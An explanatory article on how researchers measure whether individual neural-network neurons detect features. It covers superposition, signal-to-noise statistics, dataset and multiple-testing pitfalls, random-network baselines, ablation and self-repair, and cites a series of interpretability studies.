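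Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear how much would carry over to real networks. There is now some direct evidence of interference in a trained language model, though a tiny one with a single layer. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* describes a strong connection that makes the model more likely to follow the token "IN" with "utions". This sequence never occurs in the training data, so the connection only makes predictions worse. The connection makes sense as a by-product of squeezing many connections through a narrow residual stream.

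### How one neuron balances recovery against interference

In the toy networks above, features shared neurons because space was short. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, gave their networks plenty of neurons but a crowded input. They randomly mixed 512 features, each present 1/64 of the time with a strength between 0 and 1, into 64 numbers. A layer of 1,024 neurons then had to help recover the original strengths. They counted a neuron as monosemantic if one feature accounted for more than 99.9% of its response when they presented each feature separately.

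In the cleanest networks, many features had a single neuron with a negative bias. The output stayed at zero until the feature's strength reached about 0.4, then rose quickly towards the true value but stayed a little below it. Outputting zero for a weak apparent signal makes sense because the signal is probably interference, and staying below the true value makes sense because even a strong signal has some chance of being false. In a network trained on features that were four times rarer, the output began to rise at a strength of about 0.3 and came closer to the true value.

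These cut-offs roughly fit the derivation above. If a neuron's weights point along its feature's direction, random mixing into 64 numbers should give interference with a standard deviation of about 0.2 for the more common features and 0.1 for the rarer ones. The cut-offs are then about two and three standard deviations above zero, respectively.

A ReLU neuron can put only one bend in the output. Some features had two neurons, which allowed a second bend, so that the output was zero for weak signals, rose steeply for intermediate ones and followed the true value closely for strong ones. The two neurons contribute differently to this response, but one could seem redundant if they were scored separately. The networks also had about 65 highly polysemantic neurons, which together slightly raised the output for every feature in proportion to its apparent strength.

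Networks that performed a task equally well, as measured by their loss, could have very different numbers of monosemantic neurons. Higher learning rates and initial biases of −1 both led to more of them. In one network, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one monosemantic neuron each. A low ratio can therefore be an accident of training, even when a more monosemantic solution would work just as well. On an absolute-value task, though, the networks with more monosemantic neurons performed better, and with 256 to 512 neurons the networks that started with negative biases performed slightly worse.

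### Neurons that specialise in clusters

*Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, August 2026) studied a different kind of data, in which inputs fall into clusters and each cluster has its own rule for the correct output. Each input consists of 60 numbers and belongs to one of 25 clusters. The first 25 numbers identify the cluster. For cluster 7, for example, the seventh number is close to 1 and the other 24 are close to 0. The correct output is a nonlinear function of just one of the next 25 numbers, a different one for each cluster. The last ten numbers are irrelevant. The researchers trained networks with one hidden layer of 4,096 neurons on 500,000 examples, without cluster labels.

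They scored neurons in two ways. The specialisation score uses only the incoming weights. It measures how closely a neuron's weight vector lies to the plane of the two numbers that matter for a single cluster, and is the cosine of the angle between them. A neuron passes at 0.9. The monosemanticity score uses activations. It takes the neuron's average squared activation in that cluster and divides it by the sum of these averages over all clusters:

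M = E[h² | own cluster] / Σ E[h² | each cluster]

Here h is the activation and E means the average. A neuron with an M above 0.5 counts as monosemantic, while one that is equally active in all 25 clusters has an M of 0.04. Abedsoltan and colleagues calculated M only for specialised neurons and left out those whose weights were too small to matter. The last two columns below combine the paper's two pass rates. The 50-cluster figures come from a second experiment with less tidy data.

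| Activation function | Specialised | Monosemantic, among the specialised | Both, 25 clusters | Both, 50 clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16% | 66% | 10% | 22% |
| GELU (a smooth relative of ReLU) | 78% | 46% | 36% | 49% |
| ReGLU (gated) | 44% | 96% | 42% | 75% |
| SwiGLU (gated) | 58% | 72% | 41% | 27% |

The percentages are shares of very different totals. With 25 clusters, the ReLU network used about 3,900 neurons and the SwiGLU network about 250. So the ReLU network had the lowest share of neurons that passed both tests but the largest number, roughly 400 compared with 100 in the SwiGLU network. Almost no neurons specialised when the directions of the weights were randomised, so the result isn't due to chance.

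M isn't a signal-to-noise ratio, because it doesn't compare a difference in means with the spread. A neuron might put equal weight on the number that reveals its cluster and the number that determines the output. Belonging to the cluster raises the first number by 1, but the second has a standard deviation of 1 in every cluster, so the neuron's d′ for cluster membership is only about 1 before the bias and nonlinearity. The second number's variation counts as noise here, but the network needs it to predict the output. A neuron can therefore do useful, specialised work and still score poorly as a detector of its cluster.

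Abedsoltan and colleagues also prove two theorems. The first concerns ReLU networks with very small initial weights and unlimited data. Early in training, the neurons hardly affect one another, and each neuron's weights turn towards whatever direction makes its activation correlate best with the correct output. Directions that mix several clusters are unstable, so almost every neuron ends up aligned with a single cluster, and its random starting weights determine which one. With 25 clusters, about 200 neurons are enough to give a 99% chance that every cluster gets at least one. The theorem explains why the weights align early in training, but the finding that many neurons then respond mainly to their own cluster still rests on experiments.

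The second theorem shows that a network with specialised neurons can learn the task from a number of examples that grows as a fixed power of the number of clusters. Certain methods that use one set of features for all inputs can't learn it from that few examples. This is a reason for specialisation to be useful, but the proof assumes that the best-fitting network has already been found, so it doesn't show that ordinary training finds it.

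### Other causes of a low ratio

Superposition is often the first explanation for a noisy neuron, but there are several others. A later section describes a claim that superposition was misdiagnosed in vision models.

The tested feature may be broader or narrower than the one the neuron detects. Suppose neuron A from the previous section, with a d′ of 3, detects French. If a researcher tests it for "Romance language" and a fifth of the Romance texts are French, Cohen's d is only about 0.46 with groups of equal size. If the label is "Canadian French" and half of the comparison texts are other kinds of French, d is about 1.0. An overly narrow label is harder to notice in a general collection of texts. If only 1% of the comparison texts are French, d is still 2.9, and the neuron looks like a good detector of Canadian French.

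The neuron may instead respond to something that often accompanies the feature. If neuron A detects accented letters, and these occur in 90% of the French texts and 10% of the others, its d for French is about 1.8. Distinguishing an accent detector from a French detector requires French texts without accents and accented texts in other languages.

Training can produce neurons that track a blend of features. Elhage and colleagues found that when two features tend to occur together and a toy network has room for only one, it stores their sum and discards their difference. A neuron that carried the sum would have a middling signal-to-noise ratio for either feature and a higher one for a label that covered both.

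The feature may be spread over several neurons. In the toy network with five neurons, each of ten features has its own pair of neurons, so every neuron takes part in four features. If each feature is present 4% of the time and switches on both of its neurons, the chance that a particular feature is present when one of its neurons is active is only about 27%. The chance rises to about 76% when both are active. As with the "social security" neurons, ranking single neurons would miss the feature.

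Finally, two features may have been assigned to the same neuron by chance before training began, as in the earlier example of 256 features and 4,096 neurons. The expected number of such pairs is inversely proportional to the number of neurons. With 256 features, a layer needs more than 32,000 neurons to bring that number below one, so a moderately wide layer can still have some. Shi and colleagues add that noise in training, or a penalty that encourages sparse activations, can preserve these accidental pairings.

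Retraining the network from a different random start may not reveal every polysemantic neuron. Accidental pairings of features would probably disappear, but Elhage and colleagues found that correlations between features strongly influence which ones share a neuron. A pairing that survives retraining could therefore still be a mixture of two separate features.

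## How can the choice of inputs and statistics mislead?

The signal-to-noise ratio for the same neuron and label can change with the inputs a researcher chooses. Suppose that neuron A, which averages 3 on French texts and 0 on English ones, averages 2 on Spanish texts, with the same standard deviation of 1. If all the comparison texts are English, Cohen's d is 3. If a fifth of them are Spanish, d is about 2.3, and if all of them are Spanish, d is 1.

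### One neuron, several datasets

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) gave an early warning about the choice of dataset in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They collected the sentences that most strongly activated "neuron 221" in the last layer of BERT, an early transformer language model. The top sentences from the website Quora asked about the meaning of songs. Those from Wikipedia began with a date and described an event, and those from novels described characters taking things out of a pocket, coat or briefcase. Someone who looked at only one of these datasets would have given the neuron a clear but probably wrong label.

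Neuron 221 was not unusual. The average neuron had 2.5 different patterns across four datasets. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists of neurons' top ten sentences, compared with 14% of lists of ten random sentences. The figure for random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons, was 82%.

Bolukbasi and colleagues explain this partly by how BERT arranges sentences. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, and nearby sentences tend to be alike. The ten sentences furthest in any direction are therefore likely to resemble one another, whether or not the direction means anything. However, some patterns did hold in all four datasets. For 1.9% of pairs of a neuron and a common token, the token became steadily more or less frequent in every dataset as the neuron's activation rose. Chance would produce such a trend about 1.7% of the time in one dataset,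 and almost never in all four.

The "neurons" in this study were coordinates of BERT's final vector for each sentence. They belonged to the residual stream, not an MLP block, so there was less reason to expect them to be interpretable. But relying on top examples from one collection of text is a problem for MLP neurons too.

A high score on a large dataset can also depend on wording. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) fine-tuned pairs of models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones, and then trained classifiers to tell the two models' activations apart. The classifiers, which used whole layers rather than single neurons, reached an AUC above 0.999, but this dropped to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions. Zolfaghari also found that fine-tuning leaves a trace in the activations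 whatever the answers are, and that classifiers could detect this trace with an AUC of 0.99 or more. A researcher who compared a "dishonest" model with the original model could easily mistake that trace for dishonesty.

### Mixed tokens and extreme values

A transformer neuron's usual activation can vary with the kind of token and its position in the text. Suppose that in computer code a neuron's activation averages 0 on keywords and 10 on names, with a standard deviation of 1 on each, and that a feature adds 2 to both. Among keywords alone or names alone, d′ is 2. In an equal mix of keywords and names, the overall standard deviation is about 5.1 and d′ falls to 0.4.

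Pooling can also produce a high score when the feature has no effect. If the feature occurs only on names, while the comparison tokens are half keywords and half names, Cohen's d is about 1.4. Token position can create the same problem if, for example, the French texts are shorter than the English ones. Some neurons do respond to a word's form rather than its meaning, as a later section describes. In models that send each token to a few "expert" blocks, the routing itself can make a neuron look selective.

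Rare, extreme activations cause a different problem, because both the mean and the standard deviation are sensitive to them. If one input in 1,000 adds 100 to neuron A's activation for a reason unrelated to French, the true d′ falls to about 0.9. A sample of 50 French and 50 English texts will miss these inputs about 90% of the time and give a d of about 3. If the sample contains one extreme English text, d is about 0.1, and if it contains one extreme French text, d is about 0.5. Hardly any sample would give a result near 0.9. The AUC changes much less, falling from 0.98 to 0.96 with one extreme English text, so it's worth calculating both and looking at the distribution when they disagree.

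The AUC also has a weakness when features are rare. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested 18 measures by damaging the labels. In one test they removed the label from a random half of the inputs that had it, which should lower the score of a good match between neuron and label. The plain difference in means fell noticeably for only 60% of neurons. The AUC with the activation as the score, which they call "inverse AUC", fell noticeably for 53%, and the corresponding version of average precision for 99%.

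A high Cohen's d or AUC can't show that a label covers everything the neuron detects, because the unlabelled inputs greatly outnumber the labelled ones. If 1,000 inputs in a million have neuron A's feature and 500 of them lose their label, those 500 join 999,000 others in the unlabelled group, and d, with the two groups weighted equally, only drops from 3 to about 2.995.

### Calibrated concept profiles

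In *Calibrated concept profiles*, Wilam (2026) tries to control for many of these problems at once. The study measures how neurons in OpenCoder-1.5B, a language model for programming, respond to Python constructs such as the "for" loop.

Researchers often test neurons on a few hand-written templates or on passages of real text. A template fixes everything around the construct being tested, so the result may hold only for that template. Real passages vary, but in ways that nobody has written down. Wilam instead used a program to draw every prompt from a declared distribution and log the draws. The distribution lists what can vary around a construct, such as names, numbers, nesting, length and neighbouring constructs, and how often each value occurs in 253,398 public Python files.

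There are three sets of prompts:

- Set A contains the construct in its normal role, such as "for" at the start of a loop.
- Set B contains the same token in another role, such as "for" inside a comment, a string or a name. Its surroundings are meant to match those of set A.
- Set C is ordinary code, generated without any particular construct in mind.

Wilam recorded the neurons' activations at the construct's first token. Set C provides the baseline, which is the mean μ0 and standard deviation σ0 of each neuron's activation on ordinary code. To avoid pooling unlike tokens, Wilam calculated these separately for 20 kinds of position, made up of four classes of token in each fifth of the prompt. An activation x then becomes

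z = (x − μ0) / σ0

and a neuron's entry in the profile is its mean z over set A minus its mean z over set B. An entry of 2 means that the construct's role raises the activation by two ordinary standard deviations more than the token alone does.

The entry resembles d′, but the two can differ a lot, because d′ measures how well the neuron tells the two sets apart, while the entry measures how large the response is compared with the neuron's usual range. Suppose a neuron averages 4 more on set A than on set B, with a standard deviation of 1 within each set and 4 on ordinary code. Its d′ is 4/1 = 4, but its entry is 4/4 = 1.

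Running the same prompts again would give the same activations, so Wilam generated two batteries of prompts to measure noise. Each battery has 720 A prompts and 720 B prompts per construct, built from eight code shapes with 90 variants each. The second battery keeps the shapes but draws new surroundings. The unit of noise is √(2(1 − cos)), where cos is the cosine similarity of the two resulting profiles (1 if they have the same pattern, 0 if they are unrelated). This leaves out variation between code shapes, which Wilam estimated separately by resampling the eight shapes.

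Nine checks come next. Checks 7a and 7b are pass-or-fail, and the other seven measure limits on how one can use the profile.

| Check | Constructs tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement between the two batteries | 188 | Median cosine of 0.986 |
| 2. Prompts needed for a stable profile | 31 | Median of 56 out of 720 |
| 3. Effect of longer prompts | 31 | More than 5% of neurons sensitive to length for eight constructs, and 55% for "with" |
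| 4. Effect of a different mixture of surroundings | 188 | Median shift of 2.34 noise units, and under one unit for only four constructs |
| 5. Accuracy of the stated intervals | 188 | About right at the median, too narrow for 33 constructs |
| 6. Match between neighbouring constructs in A and B | 8 | Outside the planned limit for all eight |
| 7a. Shuffled A and B labels | 31 | Passed: the real profile was at least 7.2 times the 95th percentile of the shuffled ones |
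| 7b. Two halves of the same set | 31 | Passed: at least 6.0 times |
| 8. Effect of the minimum allowed σ0 | 188 | At most 0.035 noise units |

Wilam had the data to run the pass-or-fail checks on only 31 constructs, and none failed. Nineteen of the 188 constructs had failed an earlier requirement, that at least 80% of the prompts in A and B have the same token at the measured position. Most constructs that start with an operator or bracket failed it because the model's tokenizer often merges symbols with their neighbours. This left 169 constructs.

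Check 4 matters most to anyone who wants to reuse a neuron's score. Changing the proportions of names, lengths and so on in the prompts moved the typical profile more than twice as far as drawing new prompts in the same proportions did. A profile is therefore specific to its distribution of prompts, even when it is very stable within that distribution.

The baseline also affected which neurons stood out. For each construct, Wilam called the 5% of neurons with the largest entries (7,373 of 147,456) its "carriers". When Wilam replaced the 20 kinds of position with coarser baselines, the new lists shared a median of 73% to 87% of their neurons with the original lists, depending on the baseline. For between 78 and 167 of the 169 constructs, this overlap was lower than the agreement between the two prompt batteries, so changing the baseline can change the list more than changing the prompts does.

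The spread of activations on ordinary code also shrank during training, which made responses look larger relative to it. Between 4 billion and 2 trillion training tokens, the overall size of the "for" profile fell from 185 to 96 in raw activations but rose from 240 to 251 when measured in standard deviations on ordinary code. Most constructs followed this pattern, so a neuron's ratio can rise over training while its response gets weaker.

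Wilam didn't test whether generated prompts give the same results as real code, or measure how far the public Python files differ from OpenCoder's training data, which covered 607 programming languages. The study covers only one model, and its prompts were short, with a median of 55 tokens. A companion study, *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026), found that the carriers of all 169 constructs were still changing at the last checkpoint, so a list of neurons holds for only one stage of training.

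### The best of 400,000 useless neurons

If a researcher tests each of a model's 400,000 neurons on 50 inputs with a feature and 50 without, the largest |d| will be about 1 even if none of the neurons carries any information about the feature.

1. If the true d is 0, the estimate has a standard error of about √(1/50 + 1/50) = 0.2.
2. The most extreme of 400,000 draws from a normal distribution is typically about 4.8 standard errors from zero. Estimating the standard deviation from only 100 inputs raises this to about 5.1.
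3. The largest |d| is therefore about 5.1 × 0.2, or 1.0.

A d of 1 corresponds to an AUC of 0.76, and about 50 of the useless neurons would have a |d| above 0.8, which Cohen called large. Neurons in a real network are correlated, but even if the 400,000 neurons amounted to only 4,000 independent ones, the largest |d| would still be about 0.8. Trying 100 unrelated labels makes the problem worse, because the largest |d| among the 40 million pairs of neuron and label would be about 1.2. Using more inputs helps a lot. With 200 per class, the largest |d| among the useless neurons would be only about 0.5, and with 5,000 it would be about 0.1.

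The simplest remedy is to test the chosen neuron on fresh data. A useless neuron that scored 1 in the search will then score about 0, give or take 0.2. A neuron that does carry information will usually score somewhat lower than before, because the search tends to select neurons whose first score was raised by chance. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (Robbani, 2026) reports such a drop for attention heads, the separate parts of an attention block. Each head was scored by the correlation between its arrangement of demographic groups and the groups' real survey answers. For groups defined by age and party, the best of 1,024 heads scored 0.74, but when Robbani chose heads on one part of the data and scored them on another, they scored 0.59 to 0.63.

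Another remedy is to shuffle the labels, as Golub and colleagues did with their leukaemia samples. To account for the search, one has to repeat the whole search after each shuffle and record the best score. A real best score is then convincing if it beats, for example, 95% of the shuffled ones. This also accounts for correlations between neurons, because shuffling the labels doesn't change the activations. In Robbani's study, the 95th percentile of the best shuffled score was between 0.34 and 0.46 for the six types of group, and the real best scores were all higher.

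If inputs come in batches, such as many tokens from one document, each batch should stay together when the labels are shuffled, because its inputs are not independent. For the same reason, Robbani treated 240 test items from 12 pairs of groups as 12 independent observations in a later experiment. Neither shuffling labels nor testing on fresh data with the same flaw detects a confound. If all the French texts are short and all the English ones long, a neuron that responds to length will score far higher with the real labels than with shuffled ones, and will also score well on fresh data where length and language are linked in the same way.

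One can also adjust for the number of tests with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual p-value threshold of 0.05 by that number. With 400,000 neurons and 50 inputs per class, a neuron then needs a |d| of at least 1.14 to pass. This nearly always excludes useless neurons, but it would also exclude a neuron with a true d of 1 about three times in four.

*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) applied this correction to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. Knauer and Rodner searched its 2,304 neurons for ones that respond to a single type of medical diagnosis and picked the best pairing of neuron and diagnosis for each of four hospital prediction tasks. Only two of the four pairings remained significant. A top rank is weak evidence by itself, because some neuron has to rank first. One of the other two pairings had the top-ranked neuron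 for its diagnosis, but its corrected p-value was 1.00.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the selected neurons, whereas Bonferroni limits the chance of even one. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies each by the number of tests and divides it by its rank. If the 1,000th smallest of 400,000 p-values is 0.0001, the result is 0.0001 × 400,000 / 1,000 = 0.04, so a researcher who accepts 5% false discoveries can keep the 1,000 neurons with the smallest p-values.

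Correcting for multiple tests may change very little when there are fewer tests and the effects are strong. *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept Neurons* (2026) compares sets of selected neurons with random sets for 72 labels. The results were significant for 43 labels before correction and 42 after applying the Benjamini–Hochberg method.

### Untrained networks as a baseline

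A neuron can pass all of these tests without having learned anything, because even with random weights, its activation depends on the input and may happen to separate two groups of inputs quite well.

In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) re-examined a claim that an image classifier had developed neurons selective for the number of objects in a picture. The original study tested 37,632 neurons on 336 pictures of dots and other shapes and counted 9.6% as number-selective. Zhang and Wu ran the same test on an untrained network and got 12.8%. When they used 80 pictures for each combination of number and picture style instead of seven, the share in the trained classifier fell to zero.

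Zhang and Wu blame the small number of pictures compared with the number of neurons, but this can't be the whole explanation. A neuron counted as number-selective if it showed a significant effect of number (p < 0.01) and no significant effect of picture style, alone or in combination with number. A neuron that responded at random should pass this test only about 1% of the time, however many pictures there are. More likely, seven pictures per combination were too few to reveal the effects of style, and adding pictures revealed them and disqualified the neurons. So many of the neurons may have carried some information about number, but they were also sensitive to style, and training was not needed to produce them.

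*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should make this kind of comparison routinely. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some regions of its brain seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because the standard analysis didn't correct for the number of regions tested. Similarly, in the paper's first example, some combinations of neurons in a version of BERT with random weights correlated "significantly" with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for multiple tests would probably remove these correlations.

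A correction doesn't help when the random network really does contain the information. The paper therefore proposes running the same analysis on B random networks and calculating

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the trained one) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. When searching over neurons, a fair test compares the best neuron in the trained network with the best neuron in each random one.

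The paper applied the test to classifiers that use a whole layer. For the film reviews, every layer of trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the same layer in 100 random networks. For parts of speech, only the middle layers did significantly better than the random networks. The other layers can still contain the information, because much of it is already present in the vectors that represent the input tokens and survives a pass through random layers.

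Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found something similar for sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations using only a few of its many units at a time. Researchers hope these units will be easier to interpret than the original neurons. Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. A language model then described each unit based on text that activated it, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted the unit's activity on other text.

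In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar. When Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, the scores fell to near chance, so the method depended on some consistent structure in the input. Units from random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens, while those from the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range, a difference the scores did not reflect. They stress that sparse autoencoders may still find meaningful features in trained models, but that a high average score is not enough to show it.

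Neither paper measured d′ for single neurons, and the units in a sparse autoencoder are themselves trained, even if the underlying network is not. So these results don't show that random networks contain neurons as selective as those in trained networks. If a random network does contain such neurons, the ratio measured for a trained neuron is still correct, and later layers may still use that neuron. But the researcher can no longer argue that training must have produced the separation.

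Wilam's study includes data from an untrained network. For the "for" loop, the typical difference between sets A and B (the root mean square over all neurons) was about 0.08 ordinary standard deviations before training and 0.65 at the end, so the trained neurons were clearly different, at least in this model. But even in the untrained network, the two batteries of prompts gave profiles with a median cosine of about 0.71, so a pattern of responses can be fairly repeatable before the network has learned anything.

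## Can a neuron separate a feature without helping to cause the behaviour?

Yes, and a three-neuron network is enough to show it. The same network has a neuron that carries no information about the feature, even though the network can't detect the feature without that neuron.

Each input to this network has two properties. The first, s, is 1 when the feature is present and 0 when it is absent, and the two cases are equally common. The second, z, has nothing to do with the feature and varies normally around 0 with a standard deviation of 10. The neurons have no nonlinearity. To avoid confusion with neurons A and B from earlier sections, we can call them P, Q and R:

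P = s + z

Q = z

R = s

output = P − Q = (s + z) − z = s

If the network reports the feature whenever the output is above 0.5, it is always right.

| Neuron | Outgoing weight | d′ for the feature | Accuracy after setting the neuron to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.1 | 50% |
| Q | −1 | 0 | 52% |
| R | 0 | Infinite | 100% |

R separates the feature perfectly, but its outgoing weight is zero, so removing it changes nothing. Q has the same distribution of activations whether or not the feature is present, but removing it leaves an output of s + z. The network then classifies an input with the feature correctly only if z is above −0.5, and an input without it correctly only if z is below 0.5. In either case, the probability of a correct classification is Φ(0.05), or about 52%.

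Q works like the outer microphone on noise-cancelling headphones, which picks up none of the music but provides the signal needed to subtract the noise. A researcher who ranked the three neurons by d′ would keep R and discard Q.

Scoring neurons jointly would solve half of this problem. Suppose P also has its own noise, with a standard deviation of 0.1. P and Q together then have a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 by the earlier formula for several measurements, though separately they have only 0.1 and 0. But R would still look useful, because joint scores also ignore outgoing weights.

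### The ratio ignores scale

Multiplying a neuron's activation by a constant scales the difference in means and the standard deviation by the same factor, so d′ stays the same. But the neuron's effect changes if its outgoing weights stay fixed.

Neuron A averages 3 on French texts and 0 on others, with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose each unit of activation adds 0.1 to the logit of the token "le". (A logit is the raw score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities.) French text then raises the logit by 0.3 on average, which multiplies the odds of "le" by about 1.35. If we make every activation ten times larger, d′ is still 3 (30/10), and the AUC, average precision and class selectivity index don't change either. But French text now raises the logit by 3 on average, which multiplies the odds by about 20.

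A neuron with large activations doesn't necessarily have a large effect. In a ReLU network, multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 makes its activations 10 times larger without changing the network's output.

### Why removing a clear detector may change nothing

If removing a neuron with a high d′ from a real network doesn't visibly change the behaviour, the neuron may play no part in it, or it may contribute in a way the experiment doesn't detect.

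The simplest possibility is that no later layer uses the neuron's output, as with R. Training rarely produces weights of exactly zero, but an output vector can be nearly perpendicular to everything that later layers respond to. In that case, raising the activation far above its normal range should also have no effect, and removing the neuron together with others should have the same effect as removing only the others.

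A neuron may also track something that only correlates with the feature the network uses. The accent detector described earlier could be such a neuron if the model chooses its output language from common words such as "et" and "dans". The neuron would then stay inactive on French texts without accents, while the model still answered in French. Changing the neuron's activation on an ordinary French text should also not affect the output language.

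Such correlates are probably common, because training data contain far more structure than a model can use. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a model whose two inputs, x and y, always fall on a complicated curve. The model treats x and y as unrelated, but its activations still preserve the curve, so a researcher could find it there and think the model uses it.

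A redundant neuron, by contrast, does contribute to the behaviour. Suppose the output is the larger of two neurons' activations, which both equal s. Removing either neuron alone has no effect, but removing both destroys the output. The sign of redundancy is that removing the neurons together does more damage than the sum of the separate removals.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of such compensation in GPT-2 small, though in attention heads rather than neurons. The model has to continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads do much of the copying of the right name to the output. Removing all three changed the margin between the two names' logits, originally 2.57, by only 0.28, because eight known backup heads compensated. Removing the three heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage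 as the sum of their individual effects.

It's hard to know which parts to remove together, because a model with 400,000 neurons has about 80 billion pairs. Gong and colleagues start by removing a set of parts already known to matter. They then measure the effect of removing each remaining part in turn, and subtract the effect of removing that part from the intact model. The resulting score identified the eight backups among 141 heads with an AUC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. Average precision, which is more informative when so few heads are backups, was 0.56 compared with 0.10. The method depends on starting with the right set. When they instead removed other groups of three heads that did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40.

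Gong and colleagues also prove that measurements of single parts in the intact model can be insufficient. For example, let the main neuron be u = s, a second neuron be v = ReLU(s − u), and the output be u + v. While u works, v is zero on every input, like a dead neuron. If we remove u, v becomes equal to s and the output doesn't change. So v can completely replace u, even though it has no meaningful signal-to-noise ratio in the intact network.

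### Self-repair

Self-repair is when later parts of a model make up for a removal. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) described one form of it in *The Hydra Effect*. They removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters as it completed factual statements. A later attention layer then contributed more to the logit of the model's preferred token, and late MLP layers, which normally lower that logit, lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

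Comparing a component's direct effect on a logit with its total effect can reveal self-repair. The direct effect is what the component's output adds to the logit with everything else held constant. The total effect is how much the logit changes when the component is removed and later layers can change in response. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head with a direct effect of 0.5 whose removal lowers the logit by only 0.2, so later components make up the other 0.3. The comparison is less useful in early layers because they act on the output through later layers. McGrath and colleagues found that early layers had large total effects but almost no direct ones.

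Rushing and Nanda found self-repair of single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. The repair was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes removing a head improved the prediction. They attribute perhaps 30% of the repair to the model's final normalisation step, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, which scales up everything that remains.

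They doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) propose one in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*. They suggest that the parts that seem to step in were already pushing against the removed part, and that removing it merely releases the pressure. They tested four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on judging whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the total effect on the verdict.

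The researchers first noticed these neurons because their activations separated true and false statements most sharply, so in this case high separability did lead to important neurons. A search for output vectors that promote or suppress words such as "true" and "false" found the same neurons without using any activations. But it also found many others. Some had no effect on the verdict, and some pushed the model away from the correct one.

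To test their explanation, Ahmad and colleagues varied the core neurons' activation by degrees. They define a dose λ, which is 1 when the activation is normal, −1 when it has the value from a matched statement of the opposite kind, and 0 halfway between. A later unit's contribution to the correct verdict is then roughly a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose own is −0.5 and γ is −1.5. In the normal model the unit contributes −2, so it works against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0 it contributes only −0.5. A researcher who only removed the core signal would see 1.5 units of recovery and might think the unit had reacted to the damage, even though its contribution had the same linear relationship to the dose throughout.

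Of the 81 later units that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. The slope was negative in 52 of these, as in the example, and positive in the other 16, which passed the core's signal on. Lines fitted to doses of 1, 0 and −1 predicted the responses at ½ and −½ with a typical error of 9% of each unit's range. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that was checked, much less than Rushing and Nanda's estimate. The experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, so the straight-line rule may not hold for other behaviour.

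The dose scale also shows that setting a neuron to zero may not remove its information. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones. For a true statement, setting it to zero is a dose of −4. That is well past the value for false statements, so the rest of the model gets a stronger "false" signal than any real input would produce. The model might then fail on true statements and do even better on false ones. Setting the activation to its average, 4, would remove the distinction between true and false statements.

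### Large effects without a known feature

Neuron Q has real counterparts: some neurons matter a great deal, although nobody has shown that they separate a feature. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues studied "entropy neurons" in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024). These neurons sit in a model's last MLP block and have large output vectors, but the vectors point in directions that contribute almost nothing to the logits in the final conversion. In GPT-2 small, about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions are like this.

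Entropy neurons act through the final normalisation. Their output increases the norm of the residual stream, so the model divides by a larger number and all the logits move closer together. If the model is choosing between two tokens whose logits differ by 2, it gives the leading one a probability of 88%. Halving the gap lowers this to 73%, but the same token stays ahead. The neurons therefore change the model's confidence but rarely change which token is most likely.

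When Stolfo and colleagues held the normalisation fixed, some of the neurons they studied kept only a small fraction of their effect, while randomly chosen neurons kept nearly all of theirs. Someone who looked only at how the neurons' output vectors affect the logits would conclude that the model does not use those vectors. The researchers chose the neurons by their weights, not by how well their activations separated any feature.

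In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025) looked for the smallest set of units whose removal would wreck a model. They added random noise to an input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and removed them in that order until perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had risen at least tenfold. In 21 models this took 3 to 45 units. Removing three units raised perplexity from about 10 to 22,400 in Qwen2.5-72B and from about 10 to 6 × 10²¹ in Gemma-7B.

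Qin and colleagues report that removing any single critical unit had little effect, so the sets seem to be an extreme case of redundancy. But the sets may be larger than necessary. The method always removes units from the top of the ranking, so a set of 45 could include many that contribute nothing. Their "neurons" also include units in the step that writes an MLP block's result back to the stream, which are not neurons in the sense used here. And the ranking measures sensitivity to noise, not separability, so some of the units could still have a high d′ for something.

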